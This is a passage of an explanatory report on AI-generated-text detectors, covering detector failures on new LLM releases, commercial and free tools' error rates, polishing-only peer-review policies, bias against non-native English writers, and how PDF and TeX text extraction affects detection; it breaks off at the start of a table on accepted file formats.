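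Nakajima and Mizuno then trained their own detectors on pairs of original and rewritten abstracts. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of a separate set of human abstracts, and measured the share of rewrites it caught. For each LLM version, they tested four ways an institution might maintain such a detector.

| How the institution maintains its detector | Training examples come from | Share of rewrites caught |
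| --- | --- | --- |
| Builds one for the version it faces | That version | Median 99.9% |
| Retrains at every release | That version and all earlier ones from the same company | Median 99.3% |
| Lags one release behind | Earlier versions from the same company only | Above 85% for 18 of 20 versions, 26.6% for GPT-5, 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
| Never updates | The company's earliest version in the study | From under 1% to above 85%, depending on the company and version |

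Detectors are usually one release behind, because journals receive manuscripts written with a new LLM before anyone has collected examples of its writing. For most releases this did little harm. Detectors trained on Meta's earlier models caught 99.2% of the rewrites by Llama 4, even though its architecture was new. But detectors trained on OpenAI's versions up to GPT-4.1 caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5, released in August 2025. Detectors trained on Meta's Llama models caught 3.8% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, the first publicly downloadable model in Meta's Muse family, from August 2026.

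Detection rates therefore fall suddenly rather than steadily over time. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward, while one trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, which is almost two years newer. Nakajima and Mizuno conclude that a journal should decide when to recheck its detector by which LLMs have come out since the last check, not by how many months have passed.

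Updating a detector can also make it miss text from older LLMs. Detectors trained on the three GPT-5.6 versions caught no more than 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4. Authors don't all switch to the newest LLM at once, so a journal may receive papers written with a dozen versions in the same week.

### Why some releases break detectors

Nakajima and Mizuno's proposed explanation is vocabulary. If two LLMs favour the same words, a detector trained on one should recognise the other. To test this, they counted how often each word appeared in each version's rewrites and measured how far apart two versions' word frequencies were, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

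$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of word frequencies, $M$ is their average, and $D(P\,\|\,M)$ is the average, over words drawn from $P$, of the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in $P$ to its frequency in $M$. Like the total variation distance, the JSD measures how different two distributions are, and it ranges from 0 when the frequencies are identical to 1 when the two versions have no words in common. For the earlier example of three ways to open an abstract, it is about 0.04.

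Across all 253 pairs of versions, a larger JSD went with worse detection. The rank correlation was −0.85, where −1 would mean that the two orderings were exact opposites. It was still −0.80 after Nakajima and Mizuno adjusted for the time between releases, whether the same company made both versions, and the difference in length between the versions' rewrites. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions on which the detectors failed, were also the two whose vocabulary was farthest from that of any earlier version from the same company.

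This is a correlation, and other features of the prose may have changed along with the words. Still, anyone can compute the JSD from a sample of a new LLM's rewrites on the day of its release, without retraining anything, and a journal could treat a large jump as a warning that its detector needs retesting. The evidence comes from only two collapses, and whether the warning would work for future releases is untested.

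The collapses appear robust. Nakajima and Mizuno found them again with a much simpler detector that uses only word frequencies, with thresholds set at 0.5% and 5% instead of 1%, and with two other rewriting prompts. The new prompts made detection harder in general. On a smaller set of 500 abstracts, even detectors trained on the right version caught a median of 88% and 76% of the rewrites made with these prompts, compared with 97% for the original prompt.

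### Covering every LLM at once

An institution with enough time could collect rewrites from every LLM and use them all. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated two ways of doing this.

The institution could run 23 detectors side by side, one per LLM version, and flag an abstract if any detector flagged it. This caught at least 98.6% of each version's rewrites, but it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, even though each detector alone flagged only 1%. The false alarms add up because the detectors don't all flag the same human abstracts. If their errors were independent, the 23 detectors would flag about 21% of human abstracts, and if their errors were identical, they would flag 1%.

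Another option is to train a single detector on a mixture of rewrites from all 23 versions. Nakajima and Mizuno's detector of this kind flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts and missed a median of 2.8% of rewrites, but it missed 33.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, even though its training data included some. Each version contributed only a small share of that mixture, but a lack of examples doesn't seem to explain the misses, because the detector still missed 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer rewrites when they trained it on every available rewrite.

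The 23 detectors together flagged 11.9% of human abstracts because each was allowed to flag 1% on its own. When Nakajima and Mizuno set one threshold for the whole group, it flagged 1.1% of human abstracts and caught a median of 99.3% of rewrites, though it missed 16.4% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the newest LLM. This beats the single mixed detector on nearly every measure, but only an institution that already has Muse-Glimmer rewrites can get these results. Single detectors trained on the 12 to 22 oldest versions, without Muse-Glimmer examples, missed more than half of that LLM's rewrites.

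### Pangram on the rewritten abstracts

Few journals will train their own detectors, so Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram 3.3.2, which journals can buy. They sent it 400 rewrites by each of the 23 versions and the 5,000 human abstracts they had used to set thresholds. The journal *PNAS Nexus* lists Pangram among the tools it uses to assess submissions.

Pangram labelled 4,999 of the 5,000 human abstracts as fully human-written and one as fully AI-generated. This false positive rate of 0.02% (95% confidence interval up to 0.11%) matches the rate that Pangram's staff had measured on their own collection of academic writing. It is the most useful false-positive result for an editor because researchers outside Pangram obtained it and the sample is large enough to exclude a rate of 1%, at which about fifty abstracts would have been flagged. However, PNAS abstracts are freely available online,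 and Nakajima and Mizuno had no access to Pangram's training data, so they couldn't rule out that the detector had been trained on some of the same abstracts.

Pangram labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's as fully human-written. Weighting Nakajima and Mizuno's figures for each field by the number of papers gives an average of about 32% across all 23 versions. Nakajima and Mizuno were generous to Pangram in counting "AI-assisted" as a correct answer. The rewrites also kept their original dashes, curved quotation marks and other typography, which might have helped Pangram identify some of them.

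Pangram, like the detectors Nakajima and Mizuno trained, did badly on Muse-Glimmer. But it caught GPT-5, the other version their detectors failed on, more reliably than any other version, so their description of Pangram as showing the same pattern is only partly right. The most likely reason for the difference is that Pangram's makers had months to add GPT-5's writing to their training data. They couldn't do this for Muse-Glimmer, because Epoch AI was already testing Pangram 3.3.2 in June 2026, two months before Meta published the model. Newness can't be the whole explanation, though, because release date and miss rate were not significantly related across the 23 versions.

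The miss rate also varied by field. Pangram classified 45.2% of the rewritten health science abstracts as human, compared with 26.5% in the social sciences, with the life and physical sciences in between. A journal that applied the same rule to all submissions would unintentionally be stricter in practice with social scientists than with health researchers.

### Free detectors and commercial ones

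Nakajima and Mizuno ran four free detectors on the same abstracts without extra training. At a false positive rate of 1%, the median share of rewrites caught across the 23 LLM versions was 0.1% for a detector OpenAI released in 2019, 0.5% for RADAR (trained on the output of an early chatbot called Vicuna), 2.5% for Binoculars and 4.3% for Fast-DetectGPT. The best result for any detector on any version was 30.3%. Their median AUROCs lay between 0.55 and 0.67, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, so a different threshold wouldn't have made them accurate.

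Together with the RoBERTa results of Jabarian and Imas, this shows that commercial detectors are a different class of tool for someone choosing between finished products. Their advantage doesn't come from being commercial, though. Nakajima and Mizuno built detectors on the same version of RoBERTa as OpenAI's 2019 detector, a model that is free to download and small by current standards. The difference was in the training examples. OpenAI's detector learned from GPT-2's output and caught 0.1% of rewritten PNAS abstracts, while Nakajima and Mizuno's were trained on such rewrites and caught 99.9%.

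Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars don't learn from examples, but Nakajima and Mizuno ran them with their usual language models, which are small, older and very different from GPT-5.6. So a free detector can be excellent if someone keeps retraining it, and journals that buy from a detection company are paying in large part for that retraining.

### Why the tests disagree

Setting Pangram's results side by side shows that most of the disagreement is about misses.

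| Test | How the LLM produced the AI text | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jabarian and Imas | Wrote a counterpart to a passage | 0% to 0.8% by genre | 0% to 2% by genre and LLM |
| Epoch AI | Wrote from a prompt of a few words | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| Karr and colleagues | Wrote an abstract from the article | 0 of 306 | 2.6% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Rewrote the authors' own abstract | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8% by LLM |

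Epoch AI and Nakajima and Mizuno tested the same version of Pangram, 3.3.2. It missed none of the AI texts in Epoch AI's test and about a third in Nakajima and Mizuno's. The AI texts differed in length (about 500 words versus abstracts of at most about 250), in which LLMs wrote them, and in how much source material the LLM had. Neither test shows which difference mattered most. Karr and colleagues kept the papers, the LLM and the detector the same and changed only the LLM's instructions and source text. Pangram missed far more abstracts when the LLM started from the authors' own wording than when it wrote from the article. An LLM given only a topic has to choose everything itself, including the order of the points and the emphasis, so it has more opportunities to write in its own manner.

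The choice of human texts matters just as much. Originality.ai flagged 0.25% of the novel excerpts in Jabarian and Imas's test and nearly 10% of the fiction in Epoch AI's. Jabarian and Imas's tuned threshold can't explain the difference, because it was about 0.003, so low that almost any other setting would have flagged even fewer novels. Either the detector changed between 2025 and 2026, or modern short stories look more like LLM output than old novels do. The second explanation would fit Garland's argument that a false positive rate averaged over many writers can hide a much higher rate among some of them.

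Counting rules make a smaller difference. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return a mixed verdict, part human and part AI. Epoch AI counted a mixed verdict on wholly AI-written text as a miss, whereas Nakajima and Mizuno counted a verdict of AI-assisted as a catch. If Epoch AI had counted mixed verdicts as catches, Pangram's miss rate on the harder prompts would have fallen from 10.1% to 6.1%. Pangram did worse in Nakajima and Mizuno's test despite their more lenient rule, so the gap between the two studies would be wider under a common rule.

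A test can also measure the wrong thing. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) examines whether detectors learn general traits of AI writing or quirks of the collections they are trained on. Nakajima and Mizuno's material shows how easily such quirks get in. Their human abstracts came from publishing databases that turn curved quotation marks into straight ones and dashes into hyphens, while the LLMs' rewrites kept the curved marks and dashes. A detector could have scored highly by looking at punctuation alone. Nakajima and Mizuno converted all the texts to the plain characters before training their own detectors. The conversion changed 46% of the rewrites but only 17% of the human abstracts. Similarly, when Epoch AI trimmed GPT-5.5's overlong passages, it also cut the last sentence from the other passages so that an abrupt ending wouldn't mark a text as GPT-5.5's.

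The Florida ranges are hard to compare with the other results because they come without the names of the detectors. The lowest false positive rate, 0.05%, is similar to what other tests found for Pangram, and the highest, 68.6%, is similar to what Jabarian and Imas found for an outdated free classifier. The Florida results therefore don't imply that the best detectors are bad at recognising human papers.

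### What a flag is worth, and what a pass is worth

Across all of these test designs, at least one commercial detector very rarely flagged published English prose from before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged one of the 5,471 academic texts in the tests by Epoch AI, Karr and colleagues, and Nakajima and Mizuno combined. Those tests covered two versions of the detector and several fields, and none of the researchers were Pangram staff. They didn't cover unpublished drafts, which haven't been copy-edited, or authors writing in a second language. Apart from the Florida study, all the tests used abstracts or fairly short passages, whereas venues usually screen whole papers.

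Detectors rarely miss AI text when the passages are long, the prompts are simple and the detector's makers know about the LLM. This stops being true when the prompt, the source material or the LLM's release date changes.

A high miss rate does little to weaken a flag as evidence when false positives are this rare. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, of which 1,000 are AI-rewritten, and that Nakajima and Mizuno's rates for abstracts apply to papers. If the rewriting was done with GPT-5, Pangram 3.3.2 would catch 935 of the 1,000 and wrongly flag about two of the 9,000 human papers. If it was done with Muse-Glimmer, Pangram would catch only 202 and wrongly flag the same two. About 1% of its flags would then be wrong, or about 5% if the false positive rate were at the top of its confidence interval.

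In the Muse-Glimmer case, passing the detector is almost no evidence that a paper wasn't rewritten by AI, because about 8% of the unflagged papers would still be AI-rewritten, compared with 10% of all the conference's submissions. An editor who counts flags to estimate how many submissions are AI-written could be wrong by a factor of five. The penalties would also fall mainly on authors who used an older or better-known LLM, while those who did the same thing with a newer one went unnoticed.

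Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, soon after Nakajima and Mizuno finished their queries. Journals that buy the service now get a later version, so someone will have to measure again how often it misses text from Muse-Glimmer and later models.

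## Tests on edited text and on writers of English as a second language

People very often use an LLM to improve their own drafts, but tests on wholly human and wholly AI texts leave this use out. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) cites ChatGPT usage data in which nearly two-thirds of writing-related conversations involved changing a text the user had supplied. Many venues allow this within limits, and enforcing those limits requires a detector that can tell polished human text from generated text.

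### Peer reviews with five degrees of AI help

Saha and colleagues asked whether a detector could enforce a "polishing-only" policy for peer reviews, which lets reviewers use an LLM for grammar and phrasing but requires the substance to be their own. Some conferences, such as ICLR in 2026, have this kind of policy. Others have banned LLMs from reviewing altogether, as ICML, a large machine-learning conference, did in 2025.

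They began with 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, before modern LLMs existed, and used LLMs to produce four other kinds of review for the same papers. The table shows the share of each kind that three detectors labelled as AI-generated.

| How the review came about | Pangram 3.0 | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An LLM wrote it from the paper and the conference's guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% |
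| An LLM wrote it from the same material plus general advice on reviewing | 99.3% | 95.8% | 68.2% |
| An LLM expanded a human reviewer's main points, with the paper at hand | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% |
| An LLM polished a human review | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| A human wrote it alone | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

These figures come from the harder part of the data, which used five LLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at least four prompts per level. Two other free detectors flagged almost none of the polished reviews but missed more than half of the generated ones.

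The third row is hard to classify. The LLM turned about 160 words of a reviewer's points into nearly 700 words of prose, and Saha and colleagues count this as a violation, though they admit that "mixed" describes it best. Pangram has a mixed label but applied it to only 5.8% of these reviews. A referee who read the paper and noted its faults but had an LLM write the review would therefore usually get the same label as one who didn't read the paper at all.

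To produce the polished reviews, Saha and colleagues gave the LLM only the human text and told it to improve grammar, flow and clarity while keeping the structure, meaning and technical content. They discarded any result more than 1.25 times as long as the original, then read the flagged reviews and confirmed that the LLM had added no new technical points. So the 3% are real mistakes under a rule that allows only polishing. They counted only the label "AI" as an accusation and treated "mixed" as a pass.

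Of the two commercial detectors, Pangram called 74.7% of the polished reviews human, while GPTZero called only 10.5% human and most of the rest "mixed". The error rate also depended on the LLM used for polishing. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished with GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished with Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, so one reviewer could be eleven times as likely to be accused as another who followed the same rule in the same way.

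### The case against polishing-only rules

NeurIPS handled more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. Saha and colleagues point out that a 3% false positive rate on that many reviews would mean 2,250 wrongful accusations, and conclude that conferences can't currently enforce policies that allow AI only for polishing.

The forecast of 2,250 is too high because it assumes that every reviewer polished with an LLM, and Pangram flagged none of the untouched human reviews. If a third of the reviewers polished, the number falls to about 775. If another tenth of the reviews were generated outright, Pangram would flag about 7,275 of those, and roughly one in ten of all flagged reviews would be by someone who had followed the rule. That is still far too many for a conference that punishes people on the score alone.

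Saha and colleagues tried to improve detection by using information a conference has about its reviews. Giving Fast-DetectGPT the main parts of the paper under review helped it catch more generated reviews, but raised its false positive rate on polished ones from 4.6% to 9.5%. A method that compared each review with LLM-written reviews of the same paper misclassified at least 4% of the polished ones. A detector trained on peer reviews worked best, flagging 1.4% of polished reviews. However, the rate reached 11.5% for one LLM missing from the training data, and a conference can't know in advance which LLMs its reviewers will use.

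A total ban on LLMs is easier to enforce with the same tools, because flagging an AI-polished review would no longer be a false accusation. Pangram would miss most light polishing, which Saha and colleagues regard as a minor loss. GPTZero would do worse, since it labels 1% of wholly human reviews as AI. But a ban also forbids help that many venues consider harmless and that reviewers writing in a second language may need.

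Reviews in the study averaged about 350 words, and most fit in one Pangram window, so Saha and colleagues warn against applying the 3% false-flag rate to whole papers. The windows of one paper aren't independent, and the study gives no evidence of how strongly their errors are correlated. If they were independent and each had a 3.1% chance of a false flag, the chance of ten or more flags in twenty windows would be below one in a billion. A conference could also require flags on several reviews by one person, but those wouldn't be independent either.

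Saha and colleagues acknowledge that publishing these error rates lets reviewers who did break the rule blame the detector.

### How much editing counts as polishing

Other studies found that detectors flagged far more than 3% of edited texts. Karr and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash published abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and asked it to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64.4% of the edited abstracts and GPTZero 37.6%, though neither had flagged any of the originals.

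Most of the gap probably comes from the instructions. Saha and colleagues told the LLM to leave structure and content alone, whereas Karr and colleagues asked it to make the prose sound more human and to make at least some changes, without limiting it to grammar. They describe the edits as light but concede that the prompt models rewriting. Their threshold of 0.5 also includes text that Pangram classifies as only moderately AI-assisted, but a threshold of 0.6 gave almost the same result on the abstracts from 2023 to 2025.

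Pangram flagged 64.4% of the texts rewritten with an LLM. These flags are correct detections if the venue forbids such rewriting and false positives if it allows it. Improving the detector cannot settle which they are, because that depends on the venue's rule.

*ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) summarises an experiment on letters to a dermatology journal. Detectors classed 97% to 100% of the original letters as human. After ChatGPT polished the letters for readability, the detectors flagged 75% to 85% of them, though only 15% to 25% at high confidence.

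In the peer-review study, LLMs told to polish a review sometimes added criticisms the reviewer hadn't made. This happened more often when the LLM had the paper, when the prompt didn't tell it to preserve the content, or when the word limit was generous. Pangram also flagged such reviews more often, about 20% of them in the loosest set-up. A reviewer who meant only to fix the grammar can therefore break the rule without noticing.

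Milder tools led to fewer AI labels. Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion that Grammarly, a writing assistant, made on 100 human-written reviews, and Pangram labelled 89 of the results human, 11 mixed and none AI. To approximate the case of the Korean researcher's translated paper, they also used two commercial translation tools to translate reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and back into English. Pangram labelled between about 1% and at least 4.5% of these as AI, depending on the language and the tools.

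### Two detectors, two verdicts

In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) ran two free detectors over about 510,000 reviews from conferences and journals. He set the threshold for the main one, MELD, so that it flagged 0.1% of 110,080 reviews written before 2023. At that threshold, MELD flagged all 5,000 reviews in a set that LLMs had written from the paper under review. This is close to perfect for a test on unmixed text.

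Gusev then had an LLM polish 2,100 human reviews from 2018 to 2021 while keeping every point. MELD flagged 39.5% of them. Its makers designed it to recognise edited as well as generated text, so this isn't necessarily a malfunction. But a conference that allowed LLMs only for polishing and relied on MELD would wrongly accuse about two in five of the reviewers who used them that way. The 0.1% doesn't cover such cases, because Gusev measured it on texts that no LLM had polished.

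The second detector, GigaCheck, used a threshold set in the same way. It flagged only 7.7% of the polished reviews, but also only 65.6% of the 5,000 generated ones.

Gusev compared the two on 415,248 reviews from 2023 onwards. Both flagged 12.2% of them, MELD alone flagged another 24.9%, and GigaCheck alone 2.1%. They agreed on 73% of the reviews, which sounds respectable, but two detectors that flagged reviews at these rates at random would agree on about 59%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that was achieved:

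$$\kappa=\frac{0.73-0.59}{1-0.59}\approx 0.34$$

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. About two-thirds of the reviews that MELD flagged passed GigaCheck, so whether a reviewer came under suspicion would depend largely on which program the conference used. Gusev concludes that nobody should act against an individual reviewer on the basis of these labels.

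### The 2023 finding of bias

The best-known objection to detectors is that they mistake the English of non-native speakers for machine writing. It goes back to *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 practice or exam essays for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum.

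The detectors flagged an average of 5.2% of the American essays. For the TOEFL essays, the average false positive rate in the published version was 61.3%, according to Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023). All seven detectors flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and only two essays were flagged by none.

Liang and colleagues attributed the false flags on second-language essays to low perplexity, or predictable wording, which many early detectors used as a sign of AI. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes each next word easier to guess. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the others.

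To test the explanation, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays. The average false positive rate fell to 11.6%, according to Schnell. When they had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, their false positive rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. This second experiment is good evidence for the explanation because the topics and the students stayed the same and only the wording changed.

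The size of the gap between the two groups is less certain. The essays differed in age group, task and source as well as in first language, and the samples were small. Most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already an old model. Liang and colleagues had only indirect evidence about academic writing. Among 1,574 papers accepted to ICLR 2023, whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release, abstracts by authors in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity. The difference was statistically significant, but not by much (p = 0.035). They don't report running the detectors on those abstracts.

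Schnell contrasts this result with a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built their own detectors for essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. They used perplexity among other features, separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. Schnell attributes the difference to training, since these detectors had been trained on the kind of essay they would be tested on, while Liang and colleagues tested general-purpose tools on texts unlike their training data. Bias that comes from the training examples can be fixed with better examples, at least within a single exam.

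### What professional editing does to a score

A comparison between groups of writers can confuse the effect of their English with the effect of their topics. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoids this by comparing each text with a corrected version of itself. Wordvice, an English-editing company that employs Jeong, had 135,389 documents from 2018 to 2025, mostly research papers and admission essays by non-native speakers. Each had both the author's draft and the version returned by a native-speaking editor. Company policy barred the editors from rewriting with AI. In the typical document, deletions and additions together came to 17.5% of the draft's length.

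Park and colleagues ran both versions through 13 free detectors. On the drafts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The highest rates are mostly due to the threshold Park and colleagues used. They converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without checking where human writing normally falls. With that threshold, one detector based on average word probability flagged over 99% of the drafts. Saha and colleagues first calibrated a detector of the same type on human reviews, and it flagged none of the human reviews in their test.

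The comparison between draft and edited version is more reliable, since both went through the same procedure. Editing changed nearly all the detectors' scores by a statistically detectable amount, but with 135,389 pairs almost any difference would be detectable. The effect size reached 0.2, the usual minimum for a small effect, for only seven of the 13 detectors. Four of the seven gave higher AI scores after editing and three gave lower ones.

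Some of those seven shifts made no practical difference. Three of the four detectors whose scores rose had already flagged nearly every draft, so the increase could change almost none of their verdicts. The fourth, LastDE+, flagged about seven percentage points more of the pre-ChatGPT documents after editing. Among the detectors whose scores fell, a trained classifier called MAGE had less than half as many false positives after editing. Heavier editing produced larger shifts in the same directions, but the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation for any detector.

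Editing by a native speaker lowered the scores from MAGE and RADAR, which learn from examples, but raised the scores from most of the tests based on predictability. Detectors therefore do not simply penalise non-native English. Liang and colleagues' essays, by contrast, scored lower after ChatGPT revised them. The likely reason for the difference is that Liang and colleagues had asked ChatGPT for richer vocabulary, while an editor replaces an odd phrase with the standard one, which is easier to predict.

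Paying for an editor therefore doesn't reliably protect against a false flag, and with some free detectors it slightly raises the risk. The study can't show whether detectors treat native and non-native authors differently, because it included no drafts by native speakers. It also left out commercial detectors, the kind venues are most likely to buy.

### Who gets flagged now

For unaided writing, the evidence on commercial detectors is thin but much better than in 2023. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) tested detectors on 72 journal abstracts from before ChatGPT, half by authors at institutions in English-speaking countries and half by authors elsewhere. GPTZero flagged none of them. Two weaker tools, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT, flagged 17% and 32%, but ZeroGPT made more mistakes on the abstracts from English-speaking countries and DetectGPT made more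 on the others. GPTZero's result is consistent with the near absence of false flags on the dermatology letters.

GPTZero flagged none of the 36 published abstracts by non-native writers. That rules out a false positive rate near 61% on such abstracts, but the true rate could still be as high as 8%, so a smaller bias is possible. Unedited drafts like Wordvice's would be a better test, but nobody seems to have run Pangram or GPTZero on them.

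Scores for native and non-native authors may still differ when an LLM has polished their text. Pratama had ChatGPT and Gemini each improve the readability of all 72 abstracts. GPTZero rated 25% of the non-native authors' polished abstracts (18 texts) as 100% AI, against 11% of the native authors' (eight texts). Each abstract counts twice, once for each LLM. The difference in average scores was barely significant (p = 0.036), and the other two detectors showed no significant difference. The choice of LLM mattered more, since GPTZero gave a score of 100% to 28% of the abstracts polished by Gemini and 8% of those polished by ChatGPT.

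In the dermatology study, by contrast, detectors flagged polished letters at similar rates whatever the authors' language background, according to Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025) in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*. Du and Koga object that the study used American affiliation as a proxy for native English, although many researchers at American institutions grew up speaking another language. Pratama's groups have the same weakness.

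Pratama cites survey evidence that non-native speakers rely on LLMs for readability far more than native speakers do, so even a detector that treats everyone's polished text alike can wrongly flag them more often. If half of non-native speakers and a fifth of native speakers polish their reviews, and the detector flags 3.1% of polished reviews and no others, it will wrongly flag 1.6% of the non-native speakers and 0.6% of the native speakers. This difference in LLM use seems a likelier source of unfairness today than the one Liang and colleagues found, and retraining a detector on more essays by non-native speakers wouldn't remove it.

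Pangram flagged far more recent abstracts in theology than in chemistry. More use of LLMs in fields like theology, or scholars picking up an LLM's habits, would explain this better than false positives caused by the fields' normal style. Pangram flagged none of Karr and colleagues' 152 political science and theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and it should have flagged dozens if normal style were the cause. Error rates may still vary by field, since Karr and colleagues found that long words and formal academic vocabulary went with higher scores, and numbers and symbols with lower ones.

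Detection rates do differ between fields once an LLM has rewritten the text. After Gemini rewrote the recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 92.4% of them in theology and 69.9% in computer science. A theologian who asks an LLM to improve an abstract is therefore more likely to be flagged than a computer scientist who does the same, whether or not the journal allows it.

Authors who deliberately disguise AI text can evade detectors, although studies disagree on how often. Pangram and GPTZero flagged at most 4% of the disguised texts in Karr and colleagues' test, but Pangram found some AI involvement in 93% of the disguised AI-generated reviews in Saha and colleagues' test.

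## What PDF, TeX and Word files let a checker see

Researchers usually test detectors on clean plain text, but venues receive files, most often PDFs. Software must extract the text before a detector can score it, and the extracted text may differ from what a reader sees on the page. Some formats also keep traces of how the author wrote the paper, such as comments or earlier drafts, which a checker can examine without a detector.

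### How a PDF stores text

Adobe created the PDF format in the 1990s so that a document would look the same on every computer. *Brief Overview of the Portable Document Format (PDF)* (Allison, 2022) explains how this affects text extraction. A PDF is a set of drawing instructions. To show text, the file gives a position on the page, names a font and lists codes for the characters to draw there. Each run of characters may be a sentence, a word or half a word. The runs can come in any order in the file, because the drawing order doesn't change how the page looks.

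The character codes in a PDF don't have to match the letters on the page. When Allison typed "Hello World!" in Word and saved it as a PDF, the file stored the H as the code for an exclamation mark. The page looked right because the font inside the file drew an H for that code. Programs that extract text depend on a separate table in the file, which lists the real character for each code. If the table is missing or the font is damaged, the extracted text can be nonsense. This happened with a 2002 conference paper that Allison tried, which was readable on screen but useless as text. Optical character recognition (OCR), which reads letters from an image of the page, gave the best results.

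Some PDFs don't store spaces. Luo and Zhang's *All Our TeX Source Are Not Belong to You* prints the instructions that draw a sentence beginning "This is a test document" in a PDF made with LaTeX. They draw "This", move right by a third of the font size, draw "is", and so on. They also split "document" into "do", "cumen" and "t", with adjustments between the pieces about a twelfth as large as the moves between words. An extraction program has to treat the large moves as spaces and ignore the small ones. According to Allison, programs sometimes misjudge this and produce "helloworld" or "H ello world".

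A PDF can include tags that label its headings, paragraphs and tables, but many have none. Word can add them when it exports a PDF. Google Docs doesn't, as arXiv warns authors in *Submission of PDF*.

A PDF can also contain text that readers never see. Allison mentions text that has the same colour as the background or lies underneath an image, which can happen by accident. Scanning software deliberately places an invisible transcript over the picture of each page so that people can select and search the text. Extraction programs and LLMs may pick up hidden text along with the rest, which is how ICML caught some reviewers using LLMs in 2026.

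Finally, a PDF has metadata fields for the title, the author, the creation date and the program that made the file. Anyone can edit these fields. Even accurate ones reveal little about authorship, because they name the program that laid out the page. A person's paper and an LLM's would have the same program entry if both were made with the same version of LaTeX.

### One paragraph from TeX source to plain text

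Suppose a physicist writes this in TeX:

```
% ask Mei whether 40 beads is enough
We followed 40 beads in water. The diffusion coefficient
is $D=\frac{s^2}{2t}$, close to the value in \cite{perrin1909}.
```

The percent sign starts a comment, a note that TeX ignores when it makes the PDF. The dollar signs enclose a formula, and the last command points to an entry in the paper's reference list. In the two-column PDF, the paragraph sits in the left column beside an unrelated one, with the formula as a small stacked fraction:

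```
We followed 40 beads in         All samples came from one
water. The diffusion coef-      supplier, and we stored
ficient is D = s²/2t, close     them at four degrees until
to the value in [7].            the day of the test.
```

A poor extraction program could pass this to the detector:

```
We followed 40 beads in All samples came from one
water. The diffusion coef- supplier, and we stored
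cient is D = s2 2t , close them at four degrees until
to the value in [7]. the day of the test.
```

The program has read straight across the page and joined each line in the left column to the one beside it in the right, which Allison describes as a typical failure with two-column PDFs. Better software recognises the columns and keeps the sentences whole. *PDF to Text, a challenging problem*, by the developer of the small search engine Marginalia, suggests that a machine-learning model that processes the page as an image would probably do this best, but finds that approach far too slow for hundreds of gigabytes of PDFs on one ordinary server.

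If TeX breaks the word "coefficient" at the end of a line, a program extracting text from the PDF can't reliably determine whether the hyphen belongs to the word. TeX may also set the letters f and i as a ligature, a single shape that stands for both, and in some fonts nothing links that shape to ordinary letters. arXiv tells authors to check for this fault by copying text out of their PDF and looking for any missing "ff", "fi" or "fl".

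The formula cannot be recovered. The exponent is an ordinary 2 that TeX set smaller and higher, so s² has become "s2". The fraction bar was a drawn line and is missing, so "s2 2t" could equally be a product. The comment about Mei is not in the PDF, and the reference to a work from 1909 is now only a number. If the paragraph had run over a page break, the journal's name and a page number might also have appeared in the middle of a sentence.

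Stray line breaks in extracted text shouldn't affect Pangram's score because, according to Emi and colleagues, it ignores capitals and white space. Mixed-up columns are much worse, because they leave few sentences intact.

The label a detector gives a sentence can also depend on the text around it. Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, ran different versions of the same texts through Pangram and found unchanged sentences in segments with different labels. These few exploratory trials give no error rate, but they suggest that a page header or a broken formula could change the label on the intact prose beside it. Creo (2025), in *Complete Evasion, Zero Modification*, found that one detector's accuracy on PDFs could fall from 93.6% to 50.4%, about the same as guessing, with no visible change to the page.

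### Which files detectors accept

Detector makers publish lists of the files they take and the kinds of text they handle badly. The table combines the documentation of GPTZero and Turnitin with Pangram's own and with Portland Community College's *Pangram AI Detection*, a guide for teachers. (RTF is an older word-processing format.)

| Detector | Files | Length | Text it handles badly, according to its maker |
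| --- | --- | --- | --- |
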